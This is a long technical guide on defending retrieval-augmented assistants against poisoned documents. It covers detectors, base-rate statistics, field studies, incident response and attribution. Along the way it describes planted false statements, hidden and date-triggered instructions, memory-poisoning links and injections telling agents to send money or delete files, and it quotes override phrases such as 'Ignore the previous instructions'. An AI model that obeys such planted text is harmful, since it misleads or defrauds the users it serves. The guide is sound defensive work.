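| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0% |

These figures give the rule-based detector an overall precision of 86% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. The image comparison has a precision of 93% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, but it took almost 25 seconds per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds for the rule-based detector.

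The detection rates are less certain. The last row shows no missed cases in a sample of 100, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the detectors would have missed over 1,800 cases among the 61,151 résumés, more than twice as many as they found. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues take the same row as evidence that missed cases are rare.

Such checks need the original file, so they should run at ingestion. They would not help against text D, because anyone visiting the forum can read it.

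### Tests for improbable wording

Some poisoned texts contain strings of characters that no person would write. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of *n* tokens, the formula is:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 100 means the model's next-token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. A sanitizer flags texts with unusually high perplexity.

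*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) measured perplexity with GPT-2, an early language model, and reports scores but no false-alarm rate. Documents without poison scored 143. On Natural Questions, documents with token strings optimised for retrieval scored 989 and 5,726 when the strings targeted two older retrievers, but only 113 and 224 when they targeted two newer ones. Documents with a copied question scored 119, and documents that a language model had rewritten to make them retrievable scored 74. A threshold low enough to catch these last two kinds of poison would also flag ordinary text.

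GMTP applies a similar idea to the words that do most to make a document match the question. It hides those words and tests whether a language model can predict them from the rest of the text. Awkwardly inserted words are hard to predict, but the words of a fluent false statement usually are not.

### Retrieval-stage tests

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that run while the system searches. Attackers often add a short string to a document to make it rank highly, and both defences exploit this.

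RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, for example five, and embeds each one. It then averages the vectors of every set of three fragments, which gives ten vectors per document, and runs the search once with each. Averaging reduces the influence of a string that affects only one fragment. RAGPart passes the model the documents that appear most often in the ten result lists. RAGMask fetches more documents than it needs and hides a few words at a time in each. If hiding certain words sharply lowers a document's match with the question, RAGMask leaves those words out and ranks the document again.

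The test used documents unrelated to a question, with strings added to get them retrieved. It covered two collections, Natural Questions and a set of financial texts called FiQA, with four retrievers and four kinds of attack. Without a defence, at least one poisoned document reached the results for 10 to 95% of the questions, depending on the combination. The range was 0 to 14% with RAGPart and 0 to 9% with RAGMask.

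The paper gives no false-alarm rate for these defences, but it does report how often the system still retrieved at least one relevant document when there was no attack. The results for Natural Questions were:

| Retriever | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% |

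Pathmanathan and colleagues say this preserves the retriever's usefulness, which is generous, especially for ANCE. The tables also list different mask lengths for RAGMask's benefits and drawbacks, so the two may not come from the same setting.

A stricter RAGMask threshold blocks more attacks but can also lose relevant documents. In a further test on FiQA without a defence, the strongest attack got through for 95% of the questions, and the retriever found a relevant document for 74%. A strict threshold cut these figures to 7% and 66%. A looser one kept retrieval of relevant documents at 74% but let the attack through for 49%.

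Neither method can detect a false statement about the right subject. In the paper's example, "The capital of France is Berlin" is close in meaning to a question about the capital of France, so a retriever ranks it highly, as it does the correct statement. The false statement also contains no added words to detect.

### Comparing the retrieved passages

Several planted texts for one question often resemble each other, and a post-retrieval filter can use this. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a recent version of such a filter, fetches ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and embeds the rest. It then finds each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and sets a threshold in the middle of the largest gap, unless that would exceed a fixed limit. Passages within the threshold form groups.

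In one example, the question is what title a football federation gave the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel in 1992. Five planted passages call him the world's best defender. Their nearest-neighbour distances are between 0.32 and 0.36, while those of the other five passages are between 0.61 and 0.95. The threshold is therefore about 0.49, and the planted passages form their own group.

GuardRAG gives each group *C<sub>i</sub>* of at least three passages a suspicion score:

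$$S_i=\cos(q,\mu_i)\cdot\log(|C_i|+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}$$

Here μ<sub>i</sub> is the group's average vector, σ<sub>i</sub> is the average distance of its members from that vector, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A large, compact group close to the question gets a high score. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring group, even if its score is low. If there is no group of three or more, it removes only the near-duplicates.

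Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on 100 questions from each of three collections, with five planted texts per question. It removed 87 to 100% of the poisoned passages retrieved and 0 to 10% of the harmless ones, depending on the attack and the collection. When there was no poison, it removed 11.4% of the passages. Harmless sources that agree with each other can also look like a coordinated attack. When the team added paraphrases of correct passages, GuardRAG removed 35.6%, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%.

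GuardRAG can also remove correct passages along with planted ones. For a question about which county a Pennsylvania town is in, it grouped five planted passages with four correct ones and removed all nine, leaving only an irrelevant property listing. The model still answered correctly, but no remaining passage supported its answer.

CorruptRAG needs only one planted text per question, and a single text can't form a group of three. GuardRAG might therefore leave it in place, and if several correct passages form a compact group, it would remove those instead.

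*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, describes FilterRAG, another post-retrieval filter, which scores each passage separately. It is based on the observation that PoisonedRAG's texts are dense with words from the question and the false answer. A small language model first answers the question from one passage alone. FilterRAG then counts how often words similar to those in the question and this answer occur in the passage, and divides that count by the number of different words in the passage. It discards passages that score 0.2 or more.

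In the toy printer example, the formula also flags a good passage. Chunk A reads "To reset the printer password, hold the power button for ten seconds." It has 11 different words. Even without counting small words such as "the", eight of them occur in the question or the answer, which gives 8/11 ≈ 0.73. Real chunks are longer and usually score lower, but a short, direct answer to a common question could still be flagged.

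### Model activations

RevPRAG trains a classifier on the internal activations of the model that answers the question, to distinguish answers based on poisoned passages from ordinary ones. In principle, this could catch a false statement that looks harmless as text. But as Edemacu and colleagues point out, this method requires access to the model's internals, which most providers of powerful commercial models don't give customers. Flagging an answer also wouldn't show which retrieved passage was responsible. Finding that passage calls for removing passages and comparing the answers.

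For all these families, detection rates fall when attackers know the detector and adapt to it.

### Why most hits are false when poison is rare

Suppose the invented company's index of 200,000 chunks contains 20 poisoned ones, and its sanitizer has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, both invented. The sanitizer flags 18 of the 20 poisoned chunks and 0.5% of the 199,980 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Of roughly 1,018 hits, 18 are poisoned, so the precision is about 1.8%.

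In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and π the share of chunks that are poisoned, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a hit is real:

$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{hit})=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

With the same invented sanitizer, the result changes greatly with the number of poisoned chunks:

| Poisoned chunks among 200,000 | Real hits | False hits | Share of hits that are real |
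|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 180 | 999 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 990 | 65% |

This is why a detector that does very well in a paper's tests can do much worse in use. In GuardRAG's main tests, up to half of the retrieved passages were poisoned, so most of what it removed was bound to be poison. In a working system, nearly every question retrieves only harmless passages, so a larger share of what a detector removes will be harmless.

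A lower false-alarm rate helps only if the detection rate stays high. If PromptArmor had the same rates on the company's index as on the résumés, it would produce only about 100 false hits, but it would also find only one or two of the 20 poisoned chunks. Its precision would be about 1.4%, slightly worse than the invented sanitizer's.

A hit is still useful evidence because it raises the chance that a given chunk is poisoned from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 57. That justifies reading the chunk, but deleting every flagged chunk would remove about 1,000 clean ones and leave two poisoned ones in the index. If each check took two minutes, one person could check all 1,018 hits in about 34 hours, although reading alone won't always settle whether a statement is true.

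A second sanitizer of a different kind can narrow the list. In the résumé study, every checked case that both detectors had flagged was real, compared with about half of those that only one had flagged. Suppose the company adds a second sanitizer with the same invented rates and errors independent of the first one's. Both would flag about 16 of the poisoned chunks and only five harmless ones, so 76% of the shared hits would be real. But errors are often not independent. A phrase rule and an injection classifier may both flag the same article about prompt injection, in which case their agreement is weak evidence. Counting the hits from each source can also add evidence, but a source with many harmless triggers can produce many hits too.

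### Typical innocent triggers

Security writing is the best-documented kind of harmless text that triggers a sanitizer. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, a researcher at the security firm Forcepoint, notes that security specialists explain injections using the same phrases that are used to detect them. He recommends looking at the context. An investigator should check whether the page hides the text, and whether the text gives an AI system an order or quotes one as an example.

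Chunking can remove that context. If a splitter separates a quoted injection from the sentence that introduces it, the chunk looks like a real attack. It may also act like one, because the model receives the words without any sign that they are quoted. An investigator should therefore read the whole original page.

Formatting produces other false alarms. The hidden-text rules in the résumé study flagged decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and unusual headers and footers. The vision-language model sometimes labelled plainly visible text as hidden, particularly in long documents.

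Harmless posts on a technical forum can trigger a sanitizer, and those hits are not evidence against the forum. On the invented printer forum, a customer might write "Ignore the previous instructions and hold the button for twenty seconds" to correct an earlier reply, and a phrase rule would flag the post. A list of error codes could fail a perplexity test. Posts from several customers describing the same successful repair could form the kind of compact group that GuardRAG removes.

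### What researchers have found in the wild

The calculation needs an estimate of how common poison is, and field studies help only partly. In April 2026, Forcepoint published ten cases from live websites, which Sewani's team found by searching for four phrases, such as "If you are an LLM". One page tells AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another tells them to delete files. Others look more like pranks or protests by site owners, including one that asks for a poem about corn. The cases show that people publish such text, but they can't give a rate because Forcepoint doesn't state how many pages it searched.

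According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft's security team reported in February 2026 that it had found 50 distinct injection attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries after examining AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The buttons opened an assistant with a ready-made prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This shows that ordinary businesses use the technique to promote themselves. But the instruction was in a link that a user had to click, so the count doesn't measure poisoned documents in a vector database.

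In the résumé study, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran their rule-based detector on 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. They call this a lower bound because the detector misses some cases, but the count also includes false alarms. If the detector's 86% precision holds for the whole collection, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés are true positives, or 0.9% of all the résumés.

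In the longer of the paper's two datasets, the rate was 0.6 to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. That trend is less clear than the noticeable increase over the past one to two years reported in the abstract. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models was common, presumably to influence keyword searches. The study didn't test whether the hidden text changed any hiring decision.

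In the broadest count, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, or about eight per million. Site operators had placed 81% of these injections. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from users who posted comments or forum messages, the route that matters for the printer forum. Across all the sources the team searched, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases. Many of the injections were meant to protect content or identify AI crawlers, not to mislead an assistant's users.

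Most of the injections the study found on the web were also weak. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance was at most 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance was 0.2 to 1.1%. Many RAG pipelines reduce pages to plain text, so the higher figure is more relevant to them. Carefully designed instructions can succeed far more often. In a University of Turin experiment described by Search Engine Journal, hidden text in academic papers steered ChatGPT and Gemini toward positive reviews more than 98% of the time.

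These counts don't measure how many documents contain false statements planted for an AI system to repeat. The web searches were for instructions and the résumé study was of concealed text, so they would miss a fluent false post in plain view. The counts also come from collections that may differ greatly from a company's own index. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that even Google's search of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month left out social media.

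The rate of about 1% for résumés is more than 1,000 times the rate of eight per million for web pages. If these rates held for chunks, about two in three hits from the invented sanitizer would be real in a collection like the résumés, but only about one in 700 would be real in a collection like the crawled web.

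## When repeated hits count against a source

Prompt Security's *The Embedded Threat in Your LLM* (2025), a post by a vendor of AI security software, recommends logging which documents the system retrieves, because repeated hits from one source can indicate poisoning. This is common advice, but the hits it refers to are retrievals, and counting them gives different evidence from counting a sanitizer's hits, which are the chunks it flags.

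A poisoned passage can have a high retrieval count because it matches many questions. In Prompt Security's demonstration, one technical document with a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate changed the answers to questions about cloud computing and about load balancing, with a reported success rate of 80%. A good post about a common fault is also retrieved often, so retrieval for unrelated questions is more suspicious than a high count alone. Cisco's *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* introduces a scanner that searches an index for passages retrieved this way, the hubs described earlier, before they reach users.

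A high count of flagged chunks shows that a source contains a lot of text resembling an attack. The invented printer forum has nine flagged chunks out of 400. At the false-alarm rate of 0.5% assumed earlier, a harmless source of that size would have about two. It is tempting to conclude that the forum is poisoned, but the inference depends on four premises:

- The hits are distinct, so each flagged chunk has its own trigger.
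- False alarms are independent, so one of them does not make another more likely.
- Sources are comparable, so the sanitizer raises false alarms on forum posts as rarely as on manuals or wiki pages.
- The source's identity is stable, so the 400 chunks really come from one party.

### How unusual nine hits are

If all four premises hold, the calculation is short. Suppose the sanitizer flags each of *n* harmless chunks with the same small probability *f*. The number of false hits *X* then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. Its mean is λ = *nf*, and the chance of at least *h* false hits is:

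$$P(X\ge h)=1-\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{j}}{j!}$$

For the forum, λ = 400 × 0.005 = 2, and the chance of nine or more false hits is about 0.0002.

That figure would be right if the company had picked the forum in advance, but it picked the forum because it stood out among 40 sources. Any of the 40 could have stood out by chance, so the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply the figure by 40, which gives about 0.01. If all 40 sources were harmless, about one index in 100 would contain a source that looked as unusual as the forum. The probability that the forum is harmless is a different number because, as with a single hit, it also depends on how common poisoned sources are.

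Ranking sources by their number of hits would have misled the company. An average source has 5,000 chunks and therefore about 25 false hits, so the forum would have ranked near the bottom. The forum stands out only by its hit rate, which is 2.25%.

The next table gives the smallest number of hits that would have a probability below 5% after the correction for 40 sources:

| Chunks from the source | Expected false hits | Hits needed to stand out |
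|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 400 | 2 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 42 |

A source with 5,000 chunks can have 16 more hits than expected and still pass. The test is therefore much better at finding poison in a small forum than in a large staff wiki, and a source that passes may still be poisoned. The test also misses poison that the sanitizer doesn't flag, such as text D, which contains the fraudster's phone number.

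Scanning the same 400 chunks every week adds no evidence, because the same nine chunks will trigger the same rules. New hits in new posts do add evidence, but a company that tests each week's new posts separately adds 52 tests per source every year. Each test could flag a source by chance, so the company's correction for multiple testing has to include them all.

### Alerts and copies

Suppose a retrieval sanitizer logs 300 alerts for a forum, all from one flagged post about paper jams. These count as one hit. A harmless source with 400 chunks has at least one false hit 86% of the time, so the alerts are no evidence against the forum. Someone who entered 300 into the formula instead of 1 would conclude that the forum was almost certainly poisoned.

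Counting chunks instead of alerts doesn't remove every duplicate. If neighbouring chunks overlap, one phrase can trigger the sanitizer in both, and forum replies often repeat a phrase by quoting earlier posts. An attacker can also produce copies on purpose. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a case from VirusTotal, a service where people share suspected malware. Researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had used a program to turn a single file into many variants with 74 to 98% similar code. The variants did not always run, but they still counted as members of the family.

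An investigator should group near-identical passages and count each group once. The copies are still worth examining because a batch of slightly altered texts posted within a short time suggests a single author acting deliberately.

### False alarms that come in groups

False alarms can also cluster when the chunks aren't copies of each other. A thread about prompt injection may contain several harmless posts with trigger phrases, and a parser fault may put the same stray characters into many pages.

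Suppose harmless hits always come in groups of three. The expected two hits per 400 chunks are then two thirds of a group, and nine hits are three groups. The chance of three or more groups is about 0.03, over 100 times the earlier figure. A harmless index with 40 sources would then contain about one source with at least nine hits.

### Sources with different false-alarm rates

Suppose the company also loads a security blog with 400 chunks. Its articles quote attack phrases, so the sanitizer's false-alarm rate on them is 2% instead of 0.5%. Even with no poison, the blog would have about eight hits on average, and nine or more 41% of the time. Judged by the company-wide rate, this harmless blog would usually look about as suspicious as the forum.

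A much smaller difference also matters. If the true false-alarm rate on forum posts were 0.75%, the forum's expected number of false hits would rise from two to three, and the corrected probability from 0.01 to 0.15. The company can estimate the rate by having someone check the hits from similar sources, such as other technical forums. This takes a lot of text, because at a rate of 0.5%, 2,000 harmless chunks produce only about ten false hits, and the estimate could easily be off by a third.

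The company could also use the hit rates of its other sources as a baseline, but poison in those sources would distort their average. If 39 sources have a rate of 0.5% and one badly poisoned source has 20%, the average is about 1%. The forum's nine hits would look unremarkable, because the company would expect about four from a harmless source. Cisco notes that scores based on the mean and variance have the same weakness, so its scanner uses the median and the typical distance from it. In this example, the median rate of the 40 sources would still be 0.5%.

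### Who is behind the hits

The label "printer forum" covers everyone who posts there. If the crawler recorded the author of each post, the investigator can group the chunks by account. In the invented example, seven of the nine hits come from one account:

| Posted by | Chunks | Expected false hits | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 25 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Everyone else | 375 | 1.9 | 2 |

The rest of the forum has almost exactly as many hits as the false-alarm rate predicts, so the evidence counts against one user rather than the forum as a whole.

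This comparison also works without a known false-alarm rate. If the nine hits were spread at random over the 400 chunks, the chance that at least seven would fall among this account's 25 is:

$$\sum_{j=7}^{9}\frac{\binom{25}{j}\binom{375}{9-j}}{\binom{400}{9}}\approx 5\times10^{-8}$$

The forum's chunks can come from at most 376 accounts, and correcting for that many still leaves a probability of only about 0.00002. Because the test compares the account with others on the same forum, it doesn't matter if forum posts in general trigger the sanitizer more often than manuals do. But the test assumes that false alarms are independent, which is doubtful within one account. If the user's signature contains a trigger phrase and ended up in seven of the chunks, the seven hits should count as one false alarm. Reading a few of the posts would show whether this happened.

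A source's name can also pass to a different party. MITRE ATLAS notes that attackers can take over a trusted name in a public registry after its owner has deleted or renamed it, so systems that still use the old name fetch the attacker's files. An expired web domain carries a similar risk, so hits that begin on a certain date are a reason to check whether the site changed owners.

Metadata inside a chunk's text is even less reliable. In an attack that MITRE ATLAS calls false RAG entry injection, one chunk contains a passage laid out like a separate search result, with its own title, author and date. The language model may treat it as a document from another source. An investigator should identify the source from the database record and ignore any source that appears only in the chunk's text or the assistant's answer.

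### What the logs need to record

None of these comparisons is possible unless the system recorded the right things beforehand. For every question, an investigator needs:

| Log field | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Query, time, user and session | Finding the people who may have received a bad answer |
| Identifiers and text hashes of the retrieved chunks | Counting distinct hits and showing whether a text has changed |
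| Rank of each chunk | Seeing which chunks reached the prompt and which one another displaced |
| Sanitizer version | Telling a new filter rule from new poison |
| Verdict on every chunk, flagged or not | Calculating rates instead of counting alarms |
| Full answer | Checking what the user read |
| Actions taken | Finding messages sent, files opened or records changed |

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, gives a similar list of 12 attributes, including the prompt, the model's output, the retrieved documents, the tools the model called and an identifier that links events across systems. It omits a chunk's rank and the sanitizer's version. MITRE ATLAS recommends logging the decisions of guardrails, a term that includes sanitizers.

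A new sanitizer rule can raise the number of hits even when the index hasn't changed. If the company adds a rule on Monday and the forum's hits appear on Tuesday, the investigator should run the sanitizer's old version on the same chunks before looking for an attacker.

The log has to include the answer because running the question again may not reproduce it. As the Coalition for Secure AI notes, a language model can give different outputs for the same input. The coalition also recommends privacy controls for logged prompts and deciding at the design stage how long to keep logs. If the company keeps logs for 30 days and discovers a post that has been in the index for six months, it can't identify most of the people who received answers based on the post.

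Each chunk's record should identify its supplier. Snyk Labs shows a chunk stored by Open WebUI, an open-source chat application, with fields for the file name, the file ID, the account that created the entry, the chunk's position in the file and a hash. The account field identifies the uploader of a file, but for a crawled forum it would identify only the crawler, so the loader must store the poster's name in a separate field.

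### From the alarm to the affected users

The investigator should first copy the evidence, because any change to the index can destroy some of it. The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies and preserving the state of the vector database before containment. For the printer forum, the copy should include the flagged chunks with their vectors and metadata, the relevant logs and the original threads. Copying the threads is urgent because the poster can edit or delete them.

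The investigator can run each chunk's text through the embedding model again and compare the result with the stored vector. If the two clearly differ even though the model and settings have not changed, somebody may have written to the database directly, as in the attack on Qdrant described earlier. The source named in the record may then be false too.

The next step is quarantine, which keeps the chunks out of retrieval without deleting them. An operator can filter by chunk identifier, account or source, as long as every search path applies the filter. NHIMG, an industry site on the security of machine identities, recommends checking source repositories, vector stores, caches and logs as one chain. Caches need special attention because the assistant may keep giving a stored answer after its source is quarantined. Other forum users may have quoted the flagged posts, so the investigator should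 search for the text as well as the account.

Someone then has to read the flagged text in its original thread, check for hidden text and quoted examples as described earlier, and compare the factual claims with the manufacturer's documentation. They should also look for instructions that depend on a condition, such as a date or a particular question. Prompt Security describes one that takes effect only from 2027 onwards, so a passage may still be malicious even if nothing happens in a test run.

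A language model can help sort a large number of hits, but the flagged text may contain instructions that also work on that model. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI-based forensic tools can become targets and suggests running them in an isolated environment. For nine chunks, a person is quick enough, taking 18 minutes at the two minutes per check assumed earlier.

The last task is to find who was affected. The investigator searches the log for every question for which the system retrieved a suspect chunk, and collects the answers and actions that followed. If the logs are complete, this identifies everyone who could have received a bad answer from these chunks. Usually fewer people were affected, since the model may have ignored the chunk. NHIMG makes the same distinction for AI agents, where investigators have to establish whether poisoned material changed the agent's behaviour or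 merely coincided with it. Establishing whether a chunk influenced a particular answer requires attribution methods.

If the logs don't go back far enough, the company can run old questions from its support tickets against the preserved copy of the index. This shows which questions would have fetched the suspect chunks, but not what the assistant answered at the time.

### Five causes of repeated hits

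A cluster of hits from one source can have at least five causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Typical signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile site owner | Hits in page templates or staff pages, text that only crawlers receive | Stop loading the site and investigate everything it supplied |
| Compromised site or account | Sudden change in old pages or in an established user's posts, unusual logins | Warn the owner and quarantine what changed after the break-in |
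| Malicious posts by third parties | Hits concentrated in a few accounts or threads | Quarantine those accounts and report them to the site |
| Quoted examples | Visible text with an explanation around it | Release the chunks and correct the filter or the chunking |
| Parsing faults | The same fragment in many chunks, often in other sources with the same loader | Repair the loader and import the pages again |

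In the Common Crawl study described earlier, site operators had placed most of the injections and users very few, so the owner would be the first suspect on an ordinary website. A forum is different because most of its text comes from users, and the invented forum's hits are concentrated in one account.

A malicious post is also weak evidence of how well a forum's owner runs it. Trail of Bits argues that no algorithm can flawlessly decide whether a forum post is misleading or malicious, and that any sufficiently useful RAG system will inevitably index some such material. A better test is whether malicious posts disappear after someone reports them.

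In the example, the hits are concentrated in one account, which makes a hostile forum owner unlikely. A general parsing fault is also unlikely, because it would affect other users' posts too. The account may belong to an attacker, an attacker may have taken it over from an honest user, or the user may like to write about prompt injection. Reading the posts should show whether the user is just writing about the subject. To tell an attacker's own account from a stolen one, the investigator needs the account's age and earlier posts, and usually the forum owner's login records.

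Some operators use an account's history to set its risk level in advance. tianpan.co's *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* (2026), a post on a personal blog, recommends storing a risk score with every document. A customer with hundreds of legitimate support tickets would get a different score from a new account, and an employee of three years would get a different score from a supplier who sends text through an interface. This helps against accounts created for one attack, but it can do harm when an attacker steals an old account, because the planted text inherits the account's good score.

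The account's other 18 chunks need the same review as the seven flagged ones. If the sanitizer catches 90% of this author's poison and all seven hits are real, it has probably missed about one more text. If the author also writes plain false statements, the sanitizer may have missed all of them.

### What incident guidance covers

The Coalition for Secure AI bases its framework on the phases in the third revision of SP 800-61, an incident guide from NIST, the US standards institute. The phases give the general order of work, from governance and preparation through detection and response to recovery. The coalition also points to reporting laws, including the EU's data protection regulation and CIRCIA, a 2022 US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Reports under CIRCIA go to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The coalition advises companies to consult lawyers about which laws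 apply.

For RAG systems, the coalition's framework recommends quarantining the data source and validating retrieval results, then removing the poisoned data and rebuilding the embeddings. It also includes six sample playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures in a format that security software can process. The Poison-RAG playbook inspects new tags on items, quarantines any item with a suspicious tag, has people review it and rebuilds the index. It is based on an attack on recommender systems in which the attacker changes only the tags, so a forum post with ordinary tags and false text would not trigger it.

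A second playbook, for an attack called AgentPoison, fits document poisoning better. Its steps are to isolate suspicious entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base, send the retrieval records to analysts and remove contaminated entries after review. But none of the six playbooks includes a count of flagged entries by source or a rule for when to suspect a whole source. The Poison-RAG playbook has a single yes-or-no branch for whether its detector found a tag injection, with no threshold. A security team would have to supply its own triage criteria, although *Defending AI Systems*, a Coalition for Secure AI article promoting the framework, claims that every playbook includes them and is immediately usable.

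The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists signs of compromise for each layer of an AI system. Its signs of data poisoning concern training, such as a change in behaviour after retraining or unverified sources in a training dataset. Poisoned retrieval data affects answers without retraining, so an investigator relying on these signs would miss it. A separate table does link weaknesses in vectors and embeddings to the RAG poisoning entry in MITRE ATLAS.

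That entry covers false information, injected instructions and false RAG entries, and lists the technique's maturity as "demonstrated", whereas some other techniques are labeled "realized". For the memory of AI agents, the catalogue recommends recording the source of every update, keeping a history of known good versions, and quarantining or rolling back suspicious records. This advice would suit a document index equally well.

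MITRE's companion catalogue of defences is less useful so far. It links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects they involve, such as files or accounts, and MITRE D3FEND's *RAG Poisoning* states that nobody has yet defined any for this technique. In Japan, the government's AI Safety Institute treats RAG as a representative use case in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026).

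The coalition's playbooks are therefore most useful after somebody has decided that a source is suspect. They include no threshold for how many hits make a source suspect, no adjustment for a source's size and no conditions for releasing a source that turns out to be harmless. A company has to set these rules itself, preferably before the first alarm.

### When to quarantine early

Quarantine is reversible, so it needs less evidence than deletion. If *p* is the probability that the suspect material is poisoned, *H* the harm it would do per day and *L* the daily loss from doing without it, early quarantine is worthwhile when:

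$$pH>L$$

The inequality shows what should change the decision, even though a company can rarely put exact numbers into it. *H* is high if the assistant can send messages or change records, or if a wrong answer could injure someone. *L* depends on how much the company withholds and whether other sources cover the same subjects. For example, the printer forum is the only source for some faults. Without it, the assistant would have to decline questions about those faults, or it might answer from a less suitable passage that moves up the ranking.

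Quarantining only the flagged chunks would, at worst, leave the assistant without nine harmless posts for an afternoon. Withholding all 400 would also hide the 391 that the sanitizer didn't flag, and the tests above give no reason to suspect most of them.

A rollback has even greater drawbacks. The unofficial playbook *LLM Data Poisoning* recommends restoring the knowledge base from a verified backup, which makes sense if an attacker had access to the database itself. Restoring a backup to remove a few forum posts would also discard recent updates from the other 39 sources, and the company would need to know when the poison arrived to choose a clean backup.

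As a milder measure, the company could limit the assistant's use of tools for all answers that use the forum while someone reads the flagged posts. MITRE ATLAS recommends such limits when untrusted data enters an agent's context, for example by asking the user to confirm each action. These limits would restrict what an injected instruction could do, but would not stop the assistant from repeating a false phone number.

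If a company automatically quarantines whole sources, someone who wants to silence an honest forum, perhaps a competitor of the printer supplier, could post harmless text there that looks like an attack. Under the threshold in the table above, the system would block a forum with 400 chunks after eight hits. The forum already has about two from ordinary false alarms, so six posts that quote well-known attack phrases would be enough. The result resembles the jamming attack described earlier, but the attacker doesn't need to get any of the posts retrieved or to influence the language model.

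To defend against flooding AI systems with useless data, MITRE ATLAS lists limits on the number and rate of queries, among other measures. Those limits would not stop six forum posts. Quarantining the smallest unit that accounts for the hits is more effective. If all six posts come from one account, the attacker gets only that account quarantined. An attacker who uses six new accounts avoids this, but the company can repeat the test with only the posts from older accounts. If the excess hits disappear, it can withhold the new accounts' posts and keep the rest of the forum.

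This rule puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, so every quarantine needs a time limit and a person responsible for ending it. Before a source returns, NHIMG recommends reassessing trust in every retrieval source that depends on it. The company should also record why it released a chunk, or the next scan will flag the same harmless post and restart the investigation.

As soon as the invented company has copied the evidence, the sensible first step is to quarantine the nine flagged chunks and the account's 18 other chunks. Reading all 27 takes just under an hour. The remaining 373 chunks can stay available in the meantime, with the assistant's use of any tools restricted.

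## Which passage caused a bad answer

Sometimes no filter flags a poisoned document, and the first sign of it is a wrong answer. Suppose a customer of the invented company complains that the assistant told her to reset her label printer's password by phoning a number that belonged to a fraudster. The investigator has her question, the answer and, if the logs are complete, the passages that the system retrieved. The investigator must then find which passages caused the answer, a task called attribution.

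"Caused" has a counterfactual meaning here: without those passages, the answer would not have appeared. Zhang, Liu and colleagues turn this idea into an optimisation problem for their tracing system, RAGForensics. Let *X* be the stored collection, *Q* the set of questions that users have reported, and *t<sub>i</sub>* the wrong answer to question *q<sub>i</sub>*. The task is to find a set of passages *G* such that, after their removal, the system repeats as few of the wrong answers as possible:

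$$\min_{G\subseteq X}\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(R_k(q_i;\,X\setminus G),\,q_i)\ \text{matches}\ t_i\big]$$

The formula has no penalty for a large *G*, so removing the whole collection would usually satisfy it too. A useful definition must also require *G* to be minimal, meaning that removing *G* stops the wrong answer but removing only part of it does not. A passage is responsible if it belongs to at least one minimal set.

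Removing a passage from the collection can change the answer even if that passage did no harm, because the next-best passage takes its place. Suppose the system fetches two passages, the fraudulent text D and an irrelevant one, while the correct instruction ranks third. Removing the irrelevant passage lets the correct instruction in, so the answer may improve and the irrelevant passage may be wrongly blamed. Removing a passage only from the prompt, without replacing it, avoids this mistake. This shows what caused the reported answer, but checking whether the answer can come back requires the test on the collection.

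With five retrieved passages, there are only 32 combinations of passages to keep or remove, so an investigator can try them all. Running each combination several times helps because the model's answers vary. With 50 passages, there are about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, which is too many to test.

### Judging passages against the wrong answer

RAGForensics avoids this search by having a language model judge one passage at a time. It needs the reported question and the wrong answer, but no access to the internals of the retriever or the answering model. It works in a loop:

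1. Retrieve the top *k* passages for the reported question.
2. Give the judge the question, the wrong answer and one passage, and have it decide whether the passage tries to induce that answer.
3. Set aside the passages that the judge finds guilty, and count the others as harmless.
4. Retrieve again without the guilty passages, and stop when there are *k* harmless ones.

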